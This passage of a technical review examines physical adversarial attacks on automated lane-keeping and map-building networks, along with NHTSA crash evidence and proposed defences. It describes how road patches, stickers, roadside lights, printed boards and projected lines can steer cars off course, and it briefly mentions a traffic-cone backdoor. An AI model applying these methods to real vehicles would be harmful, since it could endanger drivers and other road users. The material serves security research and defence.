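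There is better evidence that automatic braking displaced the driver's steering. In the simulated steering attack, a driver with command limits steered in 40.83% of runs without automatic braking, but in only 14.17% when automatic braking with its own sensor was active. The number of accidents still fell slightly, so this conflict between braking and steering doesn't always make things worse.

It may also take a different form in a real car, where the driver can still steer during emergency braking, although hard braking leaves the tyres less grip for turning.

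### A network that takes over from OpenPilot

Chen and colleagues also tested a learned alternative to the driver. They trained a small neural network on normal driving to predict the accelerator and steering commands from the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the positions of the lane lines and the commands of the previous 0.2 seconds. While the car drives, a program compares these predictions with OpenPilot's commands and keeps a running total of the difference:

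S_new = max(0, S + δ − b).

Here δ is the current difference and b is an allowance for normal disagreement. When S passes a threshold, the network takes control, and it returns control once the difference is small again. If δ is 0.05 and b is 0.02 (both invented for this example), S grows by 0.03 per step and passes a threshold of 0.25 after nine steps, or 0.09 seconds. Using a running sum lets the program ignore a single odd command but respond quickly to several in a row.

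The network prevented 40% of accidents in the steering attack, fewer than the driver with a 2.5-second reaction time prevented. In the distance attack, it prevented nearly all the forward collisions, but its poor steering made the car leave its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.83% of runs. Chen and colleagues also made a generous assumption by giving the network correct data from a separate sensor. A car with a second, trustworthy source of lane positions would have simpler ways to use it than this network.

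With the driver, the command limits and automatic braking based on OpenPilot's data all active, halving the road's friction barely changed the result of the steering attack. But cutting friction by 75%, roughly to that of an icy road, lowered the share of accidents prevented from 47.27% to 18.33%. Chen and colleagues caution that they worked only in simulation and that their simulated driver, which follows fixed rules, may not behave like a person.

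### Hands on the wheel, but no reaction

The simulated driver was never distracted, but real drivers can be. The best evidence on this comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which expanded an investigation of Autopilot crashes in June 2022 to find out whether the system was weakening drivers' supervision.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of these, the agency could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

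| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

So in more than half of these crashes the driver had at least five seconds, twice the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allow. NHTSA also examined drivers' actions in 135 incidents and found that in 82% they did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and in 78% they did not steer or steered less than a second before it.

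Many of these drivers appeared to be following the rules, based on what the car could detect. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*, citing NHTSA's 2022 data, reports 11 crashes in which the car detected hands on the wheel but the driver took no evasive action two to five seconds before impact. Nine of the 11 cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before the crash, and four gave none at all. According to Fortune (2022), the agency wrote that drivers seemed to be complying with the system that requires hands on the wheel, but that this didn't necessarily mean they were paying attention.

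This weakens the best objection to the 2.5-second figure, which is that drivers can act faster with their hands on the wheel. They still have to notice the problem first.

Drivers can override Tesla's Autosteer by turning the steering wheel hard enough. In 55 of the 446 crashes that NHTSA examined in most detail, drivers seem to have done this by accident and not realised it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 cases the crash came less than five seconds later.

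But the same design may discourage drivers from steering when they should. When drivers tried to adjust the car's course by hand, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer, then resumed lane centering on their own. The agency called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check on the driver's attention with a system that would operate in many conditions.

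These findings don't show what share of drivers would miss a road patch. NHTSA studied crashes, so its sample leaves out drivers who intervened in time, and most of the hazards were obstacles ahead, not sudden turns. The drivers who crashed often failed to use long warnings, and a patch gives a much shorter one. NHTSA notes that when a hazard was visible for less than two seconds, an attentive driver might still have made the crash less severe, even if they couldn't have prevented it.

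The crashes in the analysis also happened before Tesla changed the system, so NHTSA's 2024 findings don't show whether the recall made drivers more attentive. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with any version of Autopilot and accepted that, in certain circumstances, the system's controls might not be enough to keep drivers supervising. NHTSA has since closed the investigation.

CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that in March 2026 NHTSA raised its investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and one concern is whether the car warns its driver adequately.

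## How far do the findings extend to newer driving systems and other disturbances?

The best-documented attacks targeted old software. Tencent Keen Security Lab and Jing and colleagues tested Tesla's software version 2018.6.1, and Sato and colleagues designed most of their patches for OpenPilot 0.7.0, from December 2019. Tesla and Comma.ai have both changed their steering software since then. Comma.ai's changes are easier to follow because the company publishes OpenPilot's code and describes its releases.

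### OpenPilot stopped steering by lane lines

OpenPilot 0.7.0 fitted a curve to each lane line, averaged the two curves and blended the result with the path its neural network predicted. Comma.ai has since replaced this with an end-to-end driving model, which doesn't need lane lines to predict the car's path.

| Release | Change |
|---|---|
| 2021 | First models trained end to end |
| July 2022 | Steering without lane lines becomes the default |
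| 0.9.6 | The network outputs the desired curvature itself |
| 0.10 (2025) | New end-to-end architecture |
| 0.11 | Training takes place in a simulator that is itself a neural network |

Comma.ai gives the 2021 date in *openpilot 0.11*. At first, drivers could choose whether to use the new mode. When it became the default in 2022, the company stopped using lane-line positions anywhere in OpenPilot's driving logic.

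Openpilot used model predictive control (MPC) for a little longer. *openpilot 0.9.7* reports that the network has directly predicted how sharply the car should turn since version 0.9.6. Comma.ai still used MPC after that change to calculate the correct answers during training, according to *openpilot 0.10*.

The network can still detect lane lines, and Yang and colleagues used it to do this in their study of production cars. But an error in the detected lines no longer changes the car's path by itself.

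### What this changes for an attacker

A patch that bent only the detected lane lines would therefore leave the steering of a newer OpenPilot unchanged. In the old design, a false line shifted the midline whatever else the camera recorded. An end-to-end model has learned where people drive in similar scenes, so kerbs, parked cars and other traffic can all affect its path, and a false line would not necessarily shift it.

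The road surface still matters. The people in the training recordings mostly drove between the lines, and a network that imitates them has to locate the lane from the same pixels. On a wide, empty road, little besides the paint shows where one lane ends and the next begins.

The mathematics of an attack may even have become simpler. Sato and colleagues had to work around both MPC and the curve fitting to get a usable gradient. Since version 0.9.6, a single network has computed a curvature from the images without either step. A white-box attacker could calculate directly how each pixel changes that curvature.

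A small error in the curvature would be enough to take the car to its lane line. The false bend in the first section did so in 1.35 seconds with a curvature of 0.002 per metre. At 45 mph, that gives a sideways acceleration of 0.8 m/s², no more than in an ordinary gentle bend. Nobody has shown that a pattern on the road can cause this error in a recent version. Chen and colleagues changed the curvature directly in their simulation of version 0.9.7, so they assumed that a patch could cause the error.

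Two features of the newer models could help or hinder an attacker. Version 0.9.7 feeds the last predicted curvature back into the network to smooth the steering. This feedback might resist a sudden false turn at first but then help to sustain it. Comma.ai also trains its models in a noisy simulator so that they learn to recover from their own mistakes. This training may not prepare them for an optimised pattern, because the pattern pushes the car the same way in every frame, whereas random noise partly cancels out.

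### Tesla's two kinds of steering

Tesla's Autosteer, which followed the stickers in 2019, still relies on lane markings. According to the *Autosteer* page of the Model 3 manual, it uses the car's cameras to detect markings, road edges, vehicles and other objects. Autosteer works between 18 and 85 mph, and Tesla still labels it a beta feature.

If Autosteer can't detect any lane markings, it may determine the lane from the vehicle ahead. This seems to address the laboratory's criticism that the car relied on lane detection alone, but it might not have helped at the intersection. The software there had detected a false line, which may not have triggered this fallback. Tesla also warns that Autosteer is unlikely to work properly where lanes branch or merge, or where objects cast strong shadows on the markings.

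The kind of steering that the laboratory tested is still in use, though in much newer software. Tesla included Autosteer with every new car for nearly seven years, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). Buyers in the US and Canada now have to pay for Full Self-Driving to get automated steering, as Jacobs reports in *Tesla is making drivers pay monthly for features the car already has*, but other markets still have Autosteer. Tesla's Australian support page lists it as part of Autopilot, and Tesla's Irish page describes it as helping to steer "within a clearly marked lane".

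According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Full Self-Driving attempts to drive to a destination on any type of road, including through intersections and roundabouts, while the driver supervises. Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

Tesla's release notes from July 2026, which Tessie's *Version 2026.20.6.6* (2026) reproduces, mention "the FSD neural network" and improvements to its training. They don't specify whether the network uses lane lines as an intermediate step, so grouping it with OpenPilot would be a guess.

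Unlike Autosteer, Full Self-Driving is meant to cross intersections like the one in the 2019 test, so it must have some way of finding its path where the lane lines stop. Stickers would have to override that to misdirect the car, and the tests on the 2018 software don't establish whether they would.

### Patches against end-to-end models

A brief search for road-surface attacks on end-to-end models from 2025 and 2026 found patch attacks, but none that clearly used a pattern lying on the road. The search was too brief to conclude that no such attack exists.

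*Off the Rails* (2026) attacks planners that generate possible paths and then score them, using recorded drives from the NAVSIM collection. On one drive examined in detail, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions. The rates of leaving the road and driving the wrong way stayed at 0% in every condition, so these models were vulnerable, but not in the way a lane-departure attack requires.

Over a larger set of drives, the patches lowered the performance of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%. Direct changes to its images lowered performance much more. The researchers conclude that this planner is not generally robust and that a single patch has only a limited effect across many scenes.

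The phone-screen test in *Beyond Crash* provides better evidence that a pattern can change an end-to-end model's steering. In normal driving, the test vehicle's average steering angle was 1.4° in one environment and 0.3° in the other. In the first environment, the left-turn pattern produced a peak of 50°, and the pattern for going straight brought the steering back to almost zero. The researchers had varied the patterns' brightness, contrast, size and sharpness during design, and the patterns worked on a real camera. But a test on a phone screen provides little evidence about a stained print lying flat on asphalt.

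### Lights and boards beside the road

Some newer systems build a map of the road while they drive. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked this process with a flashlight or a printed board at the roadside, without putting anything on the road.

Online map construction combines images from cameras around the car, six in this study. The network's encoder converts these images into a top-down representation of the scene, and its decoder outputs road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings as lines or outlines, typically of 20 points each. A planner can then search this map for a route.

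The decoder uses each part of the map to help predict the others. This works well on a straight road, where the left boundary is a good guide to the right one. At a fork or a car park entrance, one boundary turns away while the other continues straight, and the network sometimes draws both as straight.

To find such places automatically, the researchers calculated the curvature of each boundary,

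k = |x′y″ − y′x″| / (x′² + y′²)^(3/2),

where x and y are the coordinates along the boundary, and the marks denote first and second derivatives. For a circle, k is 1 divided by the radius. The program classified a scene as asymmetric if the curvature of the two boundaries differed by more than 0.3 while one of them stayed nearly straight. If the distances are in metres, that corresponds to a kerb turning with a radius of 3.3 m or less. The rule would therefore pick out tight corners and entrances more readily than the gentle curve of a motorway exit. GPT-4o, a model that processes both images and text, then removed scenes that the rule had misclassified.

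Even without interference, MapTR, the main network in the study, drew 31 of 100 asymmetric scenes as symmetric. (The paper's text gives 35, but only 31 fits the other numbers in its table.) MapTR also made the opposite mistake in 19 of 100 symmetric scenes, so its bias toward symmetry was moderate. An older network, VectorMapNet, had a much stronger bias, with 60 errors in one direction and 7 in the other.

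Lou and colleagues suspect that unbalanced training data is part of the cause, since only about a quarter of the training scenes were asymmetric. They also found that MapTR's uncertainty was lower when it wrongly predicted an asymmetric scene as symmetric than when it predicted an asymmetric one. A system that relied on that uncertainty to detect such mistakes would probably miss many of them.

The interference covers or disturbs the part of the image where one lane boundary starts to turn. This leaves the network less information about the turn, so it relies more on the opposite boundary. The researchers chose only a position for the flashlight, which they could do in a black-box attack. For the board, they also optimised a pattern, using white-box access to the network.

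They aimed either to hide a turn, which could make a destination unreachable for the planner, or to make a turn appear too early, so that the planned path would cross the real edge of the road. They tested both on 100 asymmetric scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, by simulating either a 3,000-lumen flashlight or a 3 by 2 m board.

| Interference | Some destination unreachable | Some planned path crosses the road edge |
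|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 10% |
| Flashlight, random search | 34% | 22% |
| Flashlight, designed attack | 44% | 27% |
| Board, random search | 33% | 11% |
| Board, designed attack | 44% | 21% |

The rate in the last column rose from 10% to 27%, or by 17 percentage points, though the paper's summary describes this as an increase of "up to 27%". A random search for flashlight positions, which made no use of the asymmetry, achieved 12 of those 17 points, so dazzling the camera accounts for much of the effect. The design mattered far more for the board, where the random search added only one point.

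Small errors in the map were enough to cause these unsafe paths. The designed flashlight attack lowered the map's average precision, a common detection score, only from 47.1% to 44.4%. As with lane detection, an overall score was a poor measure of the danger.

Adding lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, reduced the problem but did not remove it. On GeMap, another network, the designed flashlight attack raised the share of unsafe paths from 10% to 26% with cameras alone and from 10% to 18% with cameras and lidar.

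The researchers also attacked VAD, an end-to-end driving model that produces a map alongside its planned path. The average error in the planned path over the next three seconds rose from 0.77 m to about 3.7 m. This is some evidence that end-to-end planning doesn't remove the weakness. Oddly, though, the error was between 3.69 and 3.71 m for all four combinations of device (flashlight or board) and aim (hidden or early turn). Attacks with different aims should push the path in different directions, so the interference may have disrupted the model in general. A test with a randomly placed light could have checked this, but the paper reports none for VAD.

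### The roadside attack on a real car

Lou and colleagues then took a test car with six cameras to closed roads in an industrial park. They chose eight asymmetric scenes and put a flashlight or a 1 m by 1 m board on a tripod. The car recorded pictures from the same position with and without the interference, and MapTR generated a map from each set.

| Error in the map | No interference | Flashlight | Board |
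|---|---|---|---|
| Turn drawn as straight | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Turn drawn too early | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The interference was good at hiding turns, although the network had missed one of them even without interference. It was much less reliable at producing early turns, which are more dangerous. In one of the three cases where the flashlight worked, the right boundary disappeared from the map.

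In a few extra tests, the light affected which attacks worked. Under cloudy skies, the flashlight and the board each hid the turn in both scenes tested. At night, the flashlight could still hide turns, but no other attack worked because the cameras could barely detect the board. In traffic, a passing vehicle that briefly covered the turn could cause the same error without any attack.

The researchers judged single pictures and did not have the car drive by these maps. They acknowledge that the effect weakens once the car has passed the light or the board. The dirty road patch must also mislead the software for long enough, but Sato and colleagues at least simulated the car's movement from frame to frame. A driver would also see the flashlight, a 3,000-lumen lamp pointing at the car, even if the reason for it was unclear.

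Lou and colleagues expect commercial systems to have the same weakness, because straight roads make up most of everyone's driving data and planners rarely check the map thoroughly, but they did not test one. Their results transferred only partly even between research networks. When they tested positions and patterns designed for MapTR against VectorMapNet, more destinations became unreachable, but the share of unsafe paths did not rise.

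### Shadows, projected lines and tyre marks

An attacker can also change the appearance of the road with light, and some disturbances occur without an attacker.

| Disturbance | How it can mislead the software | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit shapes inside a shadow | Bright strips resemble paint | A car with a Comma 3X left its lane | Needs direct sun from the right direction |
| Projected lines | Light draws a line that isn't there | Lane detection reports false lines | Needs darkness |
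| Natural shadows, reflections and tyre marks | They hide real lines or resemble them | Lower detection scores | Nobody controls where they appear |

The shadow attack is the most relevant to newer software. Its road test took place no later than 2024, and OpenPilot's default mode stopped steering by lane lines in July 2022. If the Comma 3X was running a recent release, as seems likely, a pattern on the road surface moved a car with an end-to-end driving model out of its lane. But the attack exploited a step that removes shadows from images, so it isn't clear how the pattern affected a model that steers directly from images.

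The sun's direction also changes by roughly 15° an hour, so a shadow edge 3 m from the object that casts it moves about 0.8 m across the road in that time, or more than a centimetre per minute. A strip designed for one place in the lane would soon move out of position, and a cloud would erase it.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, used projected lane lines, which leave no trace on the road, instead of stickers or patches. According to Lou and colleagues, a drone or digital billboard can display such phantom lanes and make the software detect road elements that don't exist.

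Projection depends on darkness, as a rough calculation shows. A projector that spreads 3,000 lumens over 30 m² of road adds 100 lux where the picture is bright. On a street lit at 10 lux, a projected line has a contrast of 0.83 by the measure Burghardt applied to road paint. The contrast falls to 0.04 at the 1,210 lux of the miniature-road test, and to below 0.001 in bright sunlight at 111,000 lux. Headlights would also reduce the contrast at night, because they brighten the road around the line.

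*LanEvil* (2024), a benchmark by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, covers "environmental illusions" such as shadows and tyre marks. These don't require an attacker, so drivers encounter them far more often than stickers or optimised patches. But a tyre mark isn't designed to mislead lane detection, so it is less likely to keep bending the detected lane the same way for twenty frames.

Backdoors, like the one triggered by traffic cones, are a different threat because the attacker tampers with the network's training data instead of the road.

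### Which results carry over?

The physical part of the earlier findings applies to any driving system. If a newer model commands the same false turn for the same length of time, the car leaves its lane just as quickly and the driver gets no extra time to react.

There is also direct evidence that patterns in front of the cameras can affect systems that plan without a separate lane-line step. The steering changed in the phone-screen test, and VAD's planned paths became much less accurate in the roadside attack, though neither pattern lay on the road. The shadow test with the Comma 3X did involve the road surface, but its relevance here depends on which software the device was running.

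The effect of the dirty road patch on a current OpenPilot, or of stickers on a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, can only be inferred by analogy with older systems. The published success rates are little help in predicting either. Patches designed for one old version of OpenPilot failed more than a third of the time on closely related versions, and the design has changed far more since then. An old patch would probably do worse on a recent version, but a new patch designed for that version might do better or worse than the original did on 0.7.0.

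Researchers could test whether the findings extend to newer driving systems without placing anything on a road. They could redraw recorded frames from the car's new position, a method that requires only software that turns images into steering and doesn't depend on lane lines.

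## Which defences work against misleading road markings?

Several defences have made misleading patterns less effective in tests, but most of those tests used attacks designed for undefended cars. An attacker who knows about a defence can search for a pattern that works despite it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. A defence that hasn't been tested against adaptive attacks may fail once somebody tries one. A useful defence must also not disrupt ordinary driving, since cars encounter stains and worn paint far more often than attacks.

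The driver, automatic emergency braking and the substitute controller that Chen and colleagues trained all act after the car starts to turn. Other defences act earlier, on the camera image, the lane detector or the planned path.

### Filtering the camera image

The cheapest defence is to clean up each image before the lane detector processes it, because the network itself can stay as it is. Sato and colleagues tried five filters against the dirty road patch, using the same recordings as in their main test:

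- JPEG compression discards fine detail.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels.
- Gaussian noise adds small random changes to every pixel.
- Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.
- An autoencoder, a network that has learned to reproduce ordinary images, redraws the picture.

The tests covered each filter at several strengths and included drives without an attack, to check whether the car stayed in its lane. At strengths that never made the car leave its lane in these attack-free drives, 99% to 100% of attacks still succeeded, so a filter stopped at most one attack across the 80 scenarios. Stronger filtering stopped more attacks, but it also made the car leave its lane on roads without a patch.

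The researchers suspect that the filters failed because they were designed to remove digital noise too faint for people to notice. For example, a filter that rounds brightness to eight levels spaces them about 36 steps apart on a scale of 0 to 255. Rounding removes an 8-step change to a pixel almost four times out of five. The brightest stains on the dirty road patch differed from plain asphalt by about 20% of the full range, or 51 steps, so rounding can't erase them.

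Blurring removes distant lane lines along with other small details. In the hypothetical camera from earlier sections, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a line 15 cm wide covers two pixels at 75 m. A median filter five pixels wide would erase that line but leave a large stain near the car untouched. The program that designed the patch also blurred the pattern during its search, so the patch was well suited to withstand blurring.

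Sato and colleagues don't describe adapting the patches to the filters, so the filters failed the kind of test that is easier for a defence, against an attacker who didn't know about them.

### Training the detector on harder pictures

Adversarial training makes attacks part of a network's education. For each training image I, a program searches for a small change δ that makes the network f do as badly as possible. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ so that the error on the changed image shrinks. Written as a formula, the training looks for

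min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(I + δ), y) ],

where y is the correct lane, L measures the error and E is the average over the training images. Because the program attacks the current version of the network in every round, the training does prepare it for an attacker who knows its parameters. But it prepares the network only for the kind of change that the program tries.

In *Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model*, Bond (2022) applied a fast version of adversarial training to lane detection on TuSimple images. The network reached a dice score of 0.85, compared with 0.82 after standard training. (The dice score measures how well the detected areas overlap with the labelled ones, and 1 is a perfect match.) In this case, adversarial training didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

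In *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial training lowered lane detectors' accuracy under shadows, reflections and other natural disturbances by 1.45% compared with standard training. The resistance it builds to small changes in individual pixels evidently did not carry over to larger patterns.

The 2026 survey *Safety in Embodied AI* lists work by Blazevic and colleagues on training lane detectors against adversarial changes. *Securing the Lane* compares adversarial training with Gaussian noise and blur as defences against patch attacks, using four networks and the MetaDrive simulator.

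Training a detector against the dirty road patch would require a lot of computation, because each patch takes many rounds of simulated driving to design and adversarial training needs new attacks as the network changes. Sato and colleagues left this training for future work.

Zhang and colleagues proposed Attention Area Mixing, which uses the detector's natural mistakes instead of an attacker's patterns. For images on which the detector scores below average, the method uses gradients to calculate how much each part of the image influenced the output. It then smooths the result and keeps the strongest regions above a minimum size. A region that hardly overlaps a labelled lane line has probably misled the detector, so the method cuts it out and blends it into other training images. This gives the network more examples of the patterns that confuse it.

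This raised accuracy by 3.76% on average, compared with 1.24% for the other methods tested. The paper's summary describes the gain as "under illumination effects", but its results section gives the same figure as an average across the types of disturbance. Natural disturbances had lowered the accuracy of the two detectors in this test by 5.3 and 4.4 percentage points, so a gain of 3.76 points would make up for most of the loss.

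However, the gain was measured without any attacks, so it is not evidence of protection against stickers or optimised patches. It was also measured in benchmark accuracy, which barely predicted how far a car deviated under attack in Sato and Chen's tests.

In 2025, Lou and colleagues tried to protect MapTR, a network that builds road maps, from their own roadside flashlight and printed board attacks. They retrained it with ten more passes through 2,471 frames of asymmetric roads, which it had handled badly. Retraining reduced the share of attacked scenes with an unreachable destination by up to 11% and the share with an unsafe planned path by up to 3%. Both figures appear to be percentage points. The designed flashlight attack had raised the unsafe share from 10% to 27%, so retraining removed only a small part of that effect. In describing this defence, they don't mention testing an attack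 redesigned for the retrained network.

### A second network that checks the lines

In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021) left the lane detector unchanged and added a small second network to classify each detected line as real or false. Their program fits a curve to the line, takes a row of pixels across the curve at each point and stacks the rows. This straightens the line, so real paint appears as an upright stripe in a 128-by-40-pixel image, even where the road bends. If the detector has reported a line where there is no paint, the stripe is missing.

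The researchers trained the second network on labelled lines as real examples and generated curves as false ones. The false curves begin on a real line and veer away from it further ahead. The dirty road patch causes a similar error, so the check could in principle detect it.

They tested the check on TuSimple images with a lane detector called LaneNet. One attack changed every pixel by up to 8 of 255 steps, which would require tampering with the camera or its data. Another put a patch about 3 feet square on the road, in any colours the program chose. They also made adaptive versions of the attacks, designed to fool both the detector and the check. The table gives the share of false lines that the check missed at different levels of strictness.

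| Real lines wrongly flagged | Whole image, not adaptive | Whole image, adaptive | Road patch, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

This is the only defence with reported results here that was tested against an attacker who knew of it, and it did well at the 5% setting. But a car would run the check on two lines 20 times a second. If the mistakes were independent, the check would wrongly flag a line in about two frames every second. At the 1% setting, false flags would fall to about one every 2.5 seconds, but the check would miss half of the adaptive whole-image attacks.

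Waiting for ten suspicious frames in a row before reacting would take the car half a second, and the dirty road patch needs only about 0.9 seconds to move the car to the lane line. A stretch of worn paint could also produce ten such frames in a row.

The patch results come from an easy test. The small patches changed the detected lines only near the patches themselves, so they couldn't produce the complete false line the attacker wanted. The researchers still had the check examine the path of that intended line, not the line the detector reported. Most of the straightened picture probably showed bare road, which is easy to reject. They did not test the much longer dirty road patch. They also didn't test stickers, which might be harder to reject because they put a real mark along the false line.

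A better adaptive attack may also exist. Xu and colleagues couldn't calculate gradients through the straightening step, so their attack first fooled the detector and then changed the pixels along the false line to fool the check. The second stage could undo some of the first, and repeating both stages up to four times made the attack weaker. They suggest that future work try a single attack on both networks. The straightening step may not prevent such an attack for long, since Sato and colleagues had already found a way to calculate gradients through curve fitting.

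The check takes only about 3 milliseconds per frame. It can warn that a line is false, but it doesn't find the real one, and the researchers leave open what the car should do after a warning.

### Steering with an uncertain lane

Another approach is to limit how the car responds to a doubtful lane detection, since the detector will sometimes be wrong. Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) built such a system into OpenPilot in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*. Three of them had also worked on the dirty road patch.

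OpenPilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached the patch. The standard software responded by relying more on the network's predicted path, but the patch bent that path too. The modified version treats low confidence as a sign of a possible attack and estimates how far each of the 192 points on a line could be from its true position.

The estimate has two parts. The network predicts the first, σ_data, which covers noise in the image. For the second, σ_model, the software runs the network 20 times on the same frame, each time with a random 20% of its units switched off, and measures how much the answers differ. The total is

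σ² = σ_data² + σ_model².

The software then moves each line inward by its σ, which leaves a narrower corridor that often closes further ahead. Next, it adds up the uncertainties along the left and right lines, U_L and U_R, and calculates a path from the moved lines p_L and p_R:

path = (U_R · p_L + U_L · p_R) / (U_L + U_R).

The less certain line therefore has less influence. Finally, the software blends this path with OpenPilot's usual one, giving the new path more weight when confidence is low.

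In a worked example of this formula, the patch makes a straight lane 3.6 m wide appear to bend 0.4 m to the left at a distance of 20 m. The detector therefore places the left line at 2.2 m and the right line at −1.4 m, with positive numbers to the left. The example keeps the ratio of the two uncertainties constant along the whole line and leaves out the final blending.

| σ left | σ right | Moved lines | Path at 20 m |
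|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.7 m and −0.9 m | 0.40 m left |
| 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 1.6 m and −1.0 m | 0.04 m left |
| 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 1.8 m and −0.8 m | 0.76 m left |

The path formula leaves the false bend unchanged if both lines are equally uncertain. It almost removes the bend in the second case but nearly doubles it in the third. The formula alone is therefore not a reliable defence, and much of the protection probably comes from three other changes.

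The first change is in model predictive control, where a penalty now grows as the planned path approaches the edges of the narrow corridor. The second is a short memory that lets the software use the most confident result from the last seven frames (0.35 seconds) when confidence is low. This helped in the tests, but after seven misread frames in a row, the memory contains only misread results. The third change is to brake at the maximum rate while confidence remains low.

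On a recorded highway drive at 20 m/s, the system reduced the lateral deviation by 66.8%, from more than 1.5 m. Braking played no part in this result because the recording fixed the car's speed. Tests in the LGSVL simulator varied the patch's position and the share of its pixels that the pattern could change. Standard OpenPilot deviated by 0.8 to 1.2 m and the new version by 0.1 to 0.4 m, a reduction of 55.34% to 90.76%. The new version's deviations were all below the 0.735 m that takes a car to the line of a highway lane, but the larger ones exceeded the 0.285 m that does so on a narrow local road.

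These are the best results against the dirty road patch in a moving car, although the car was simulated. The researchers also report that the car stayed centred without an attack, but they tested this on a straight highway, which is an easy case. Hard braking on every drop in confidence could be dangerous elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that OpenPilot's vision model had low confidence 8% of the time even where lane lines were clear. The two studies may define low confidence differently, but a car that braked hard for even a fraction of that time would endanger the traffic behind it.

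Jiao and colleagues did not test a patch designed to defeat their system. An attacker with white-box access could change the search objective to also reward high confidence, and the defence might then never switch on. Even without such an effort, wrong results can come with low uncertainty. Lou and colleagues, who also measured uncertainty by switching off random units, found that MapTR was less uncertain when it wrongly drew asymmetric roads as symmetric than when it predicted asymmetric ones. The three small squares that Tencent Keen Security Lab added to a camera picture also produced a line with high confidence.

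### Comparing the lane with a map

Sato and colleagues suggest comparing the detected lane with a high-definition map, which stores the positions of lane lines in detail. A map made before an attack isn't affected by markings added to the road. But the comparison depends on the car's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is wrong by 30 cm, the detected lane will be 30 cm away from the mapped lane even when the detector has made no mistake.

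On a local road with 2.7 m lanes, a car touches the lane line after moving 0.285 m sideways. To detect an attack by then, the check would have to raise an alarm at a disagreement of 0.285 m or less. The following example assumes a perfect lane detector and a normally distributed sideways position error. "Typical error" means the standard deviation of that position error.

| Typical position error | Disagreement that triggers an alarm | Frames with a false alarm |
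|---|---|---|
| 0.285 m | 0.285 m | 32% |
| 0.285 m | 0.855 m | 0.3% |
| 0.10 m | 0.285 m | 0.4% |

If the typical position error is as large as the threshold, the system would raise a false alarm in almost a third of frames. Tripling the threshold would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the car could then be 0.57 m over the line before the alarm. Better positioning makes the stricter threshold more practical, although a false alarm in 0.4% of frames is still about five a minute. Position errors also tend to change slowly, so false alarms would come in long runs, and requiring several in a row would remove few of them.

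An error in the car's heading adds to the problem. An error of 1° moves the mapped lane 0.35 m sideways at a distance of 20 m.

Comparing how sharply the detected and mapped lanes curve might avoid some of these false alarms. A wrong position shifts a straight line and a wrong heading tilts it, but neither makes it curve. The false bend y = 0.001x² would still differ from a straight road by a curvature of 0.002 per metre. This check would miss a false line that was straight but slanted, and it would need to measure curvature precisely from noisy detections. The idea follows from the geometry. Sato and colleagues tested no map checks, so they have no results for this one, including against an adaptive attacker.

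*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the reverse check, in which lane detection exposes an attack on the car's estimated position. The researchers calculate that lane markings were available often enough to help against 99.2% of attack attempts. But a disagreement between camera and map doesn't show which is wrong, so false markings could still mislead a car that always trusted the camera, and always trusting the map would leave it vulnerable to a false position.

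The researchers accept that an attacker who targeted both at once could bypass their check. They argue that this would be hard because a position attack has unpredictable effects, so the attacker wouldn't know where to place the marking. They also point out that the check responds only after the car has deviated somewhat.

In 2021, Sato and colleagues wrote that Level 2 cars generally didn't use high-definition maps, which are expensive to make and maintain. By 2025, according to Lou and colleagues, companies including Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto had adopted software that builds maps from a car's own sensors, and driving companies were combining such maps from many vehicles. This makes maps cheaper to update but less independent of what the cameras detect. Lou and colleagues warn that one flawed map could spread to every car that uses the shared version.

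### Lidar, other vehicles and earlier frames

Lidar can detect lane paint because the paint reflects laser light differently from the surrounding road. A stain designed to mislead a camera might not produce the same false line in lidar data. Sato and colleagues considered lidar less practical than maps because Level 2 cars generally lacked it in 2021 and a sensor cost at least $4,000. They took that price from a 2018 article, so it is a poor guide to costs in 2026.

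A network that combines lidar with cameras, instead of using lidar as a separate check, can still be misled. Under the roadside attacks by Lou and colleagues, the camera-and-lidar version of GeMap planned unsafe paths in up to 18% of scenes because it still depended on the cameras. Those attacks did not affect the lidar, but the researchers suggest that stronger ones could send false laser signals or use objects whose colour and shape mislead both sensors.

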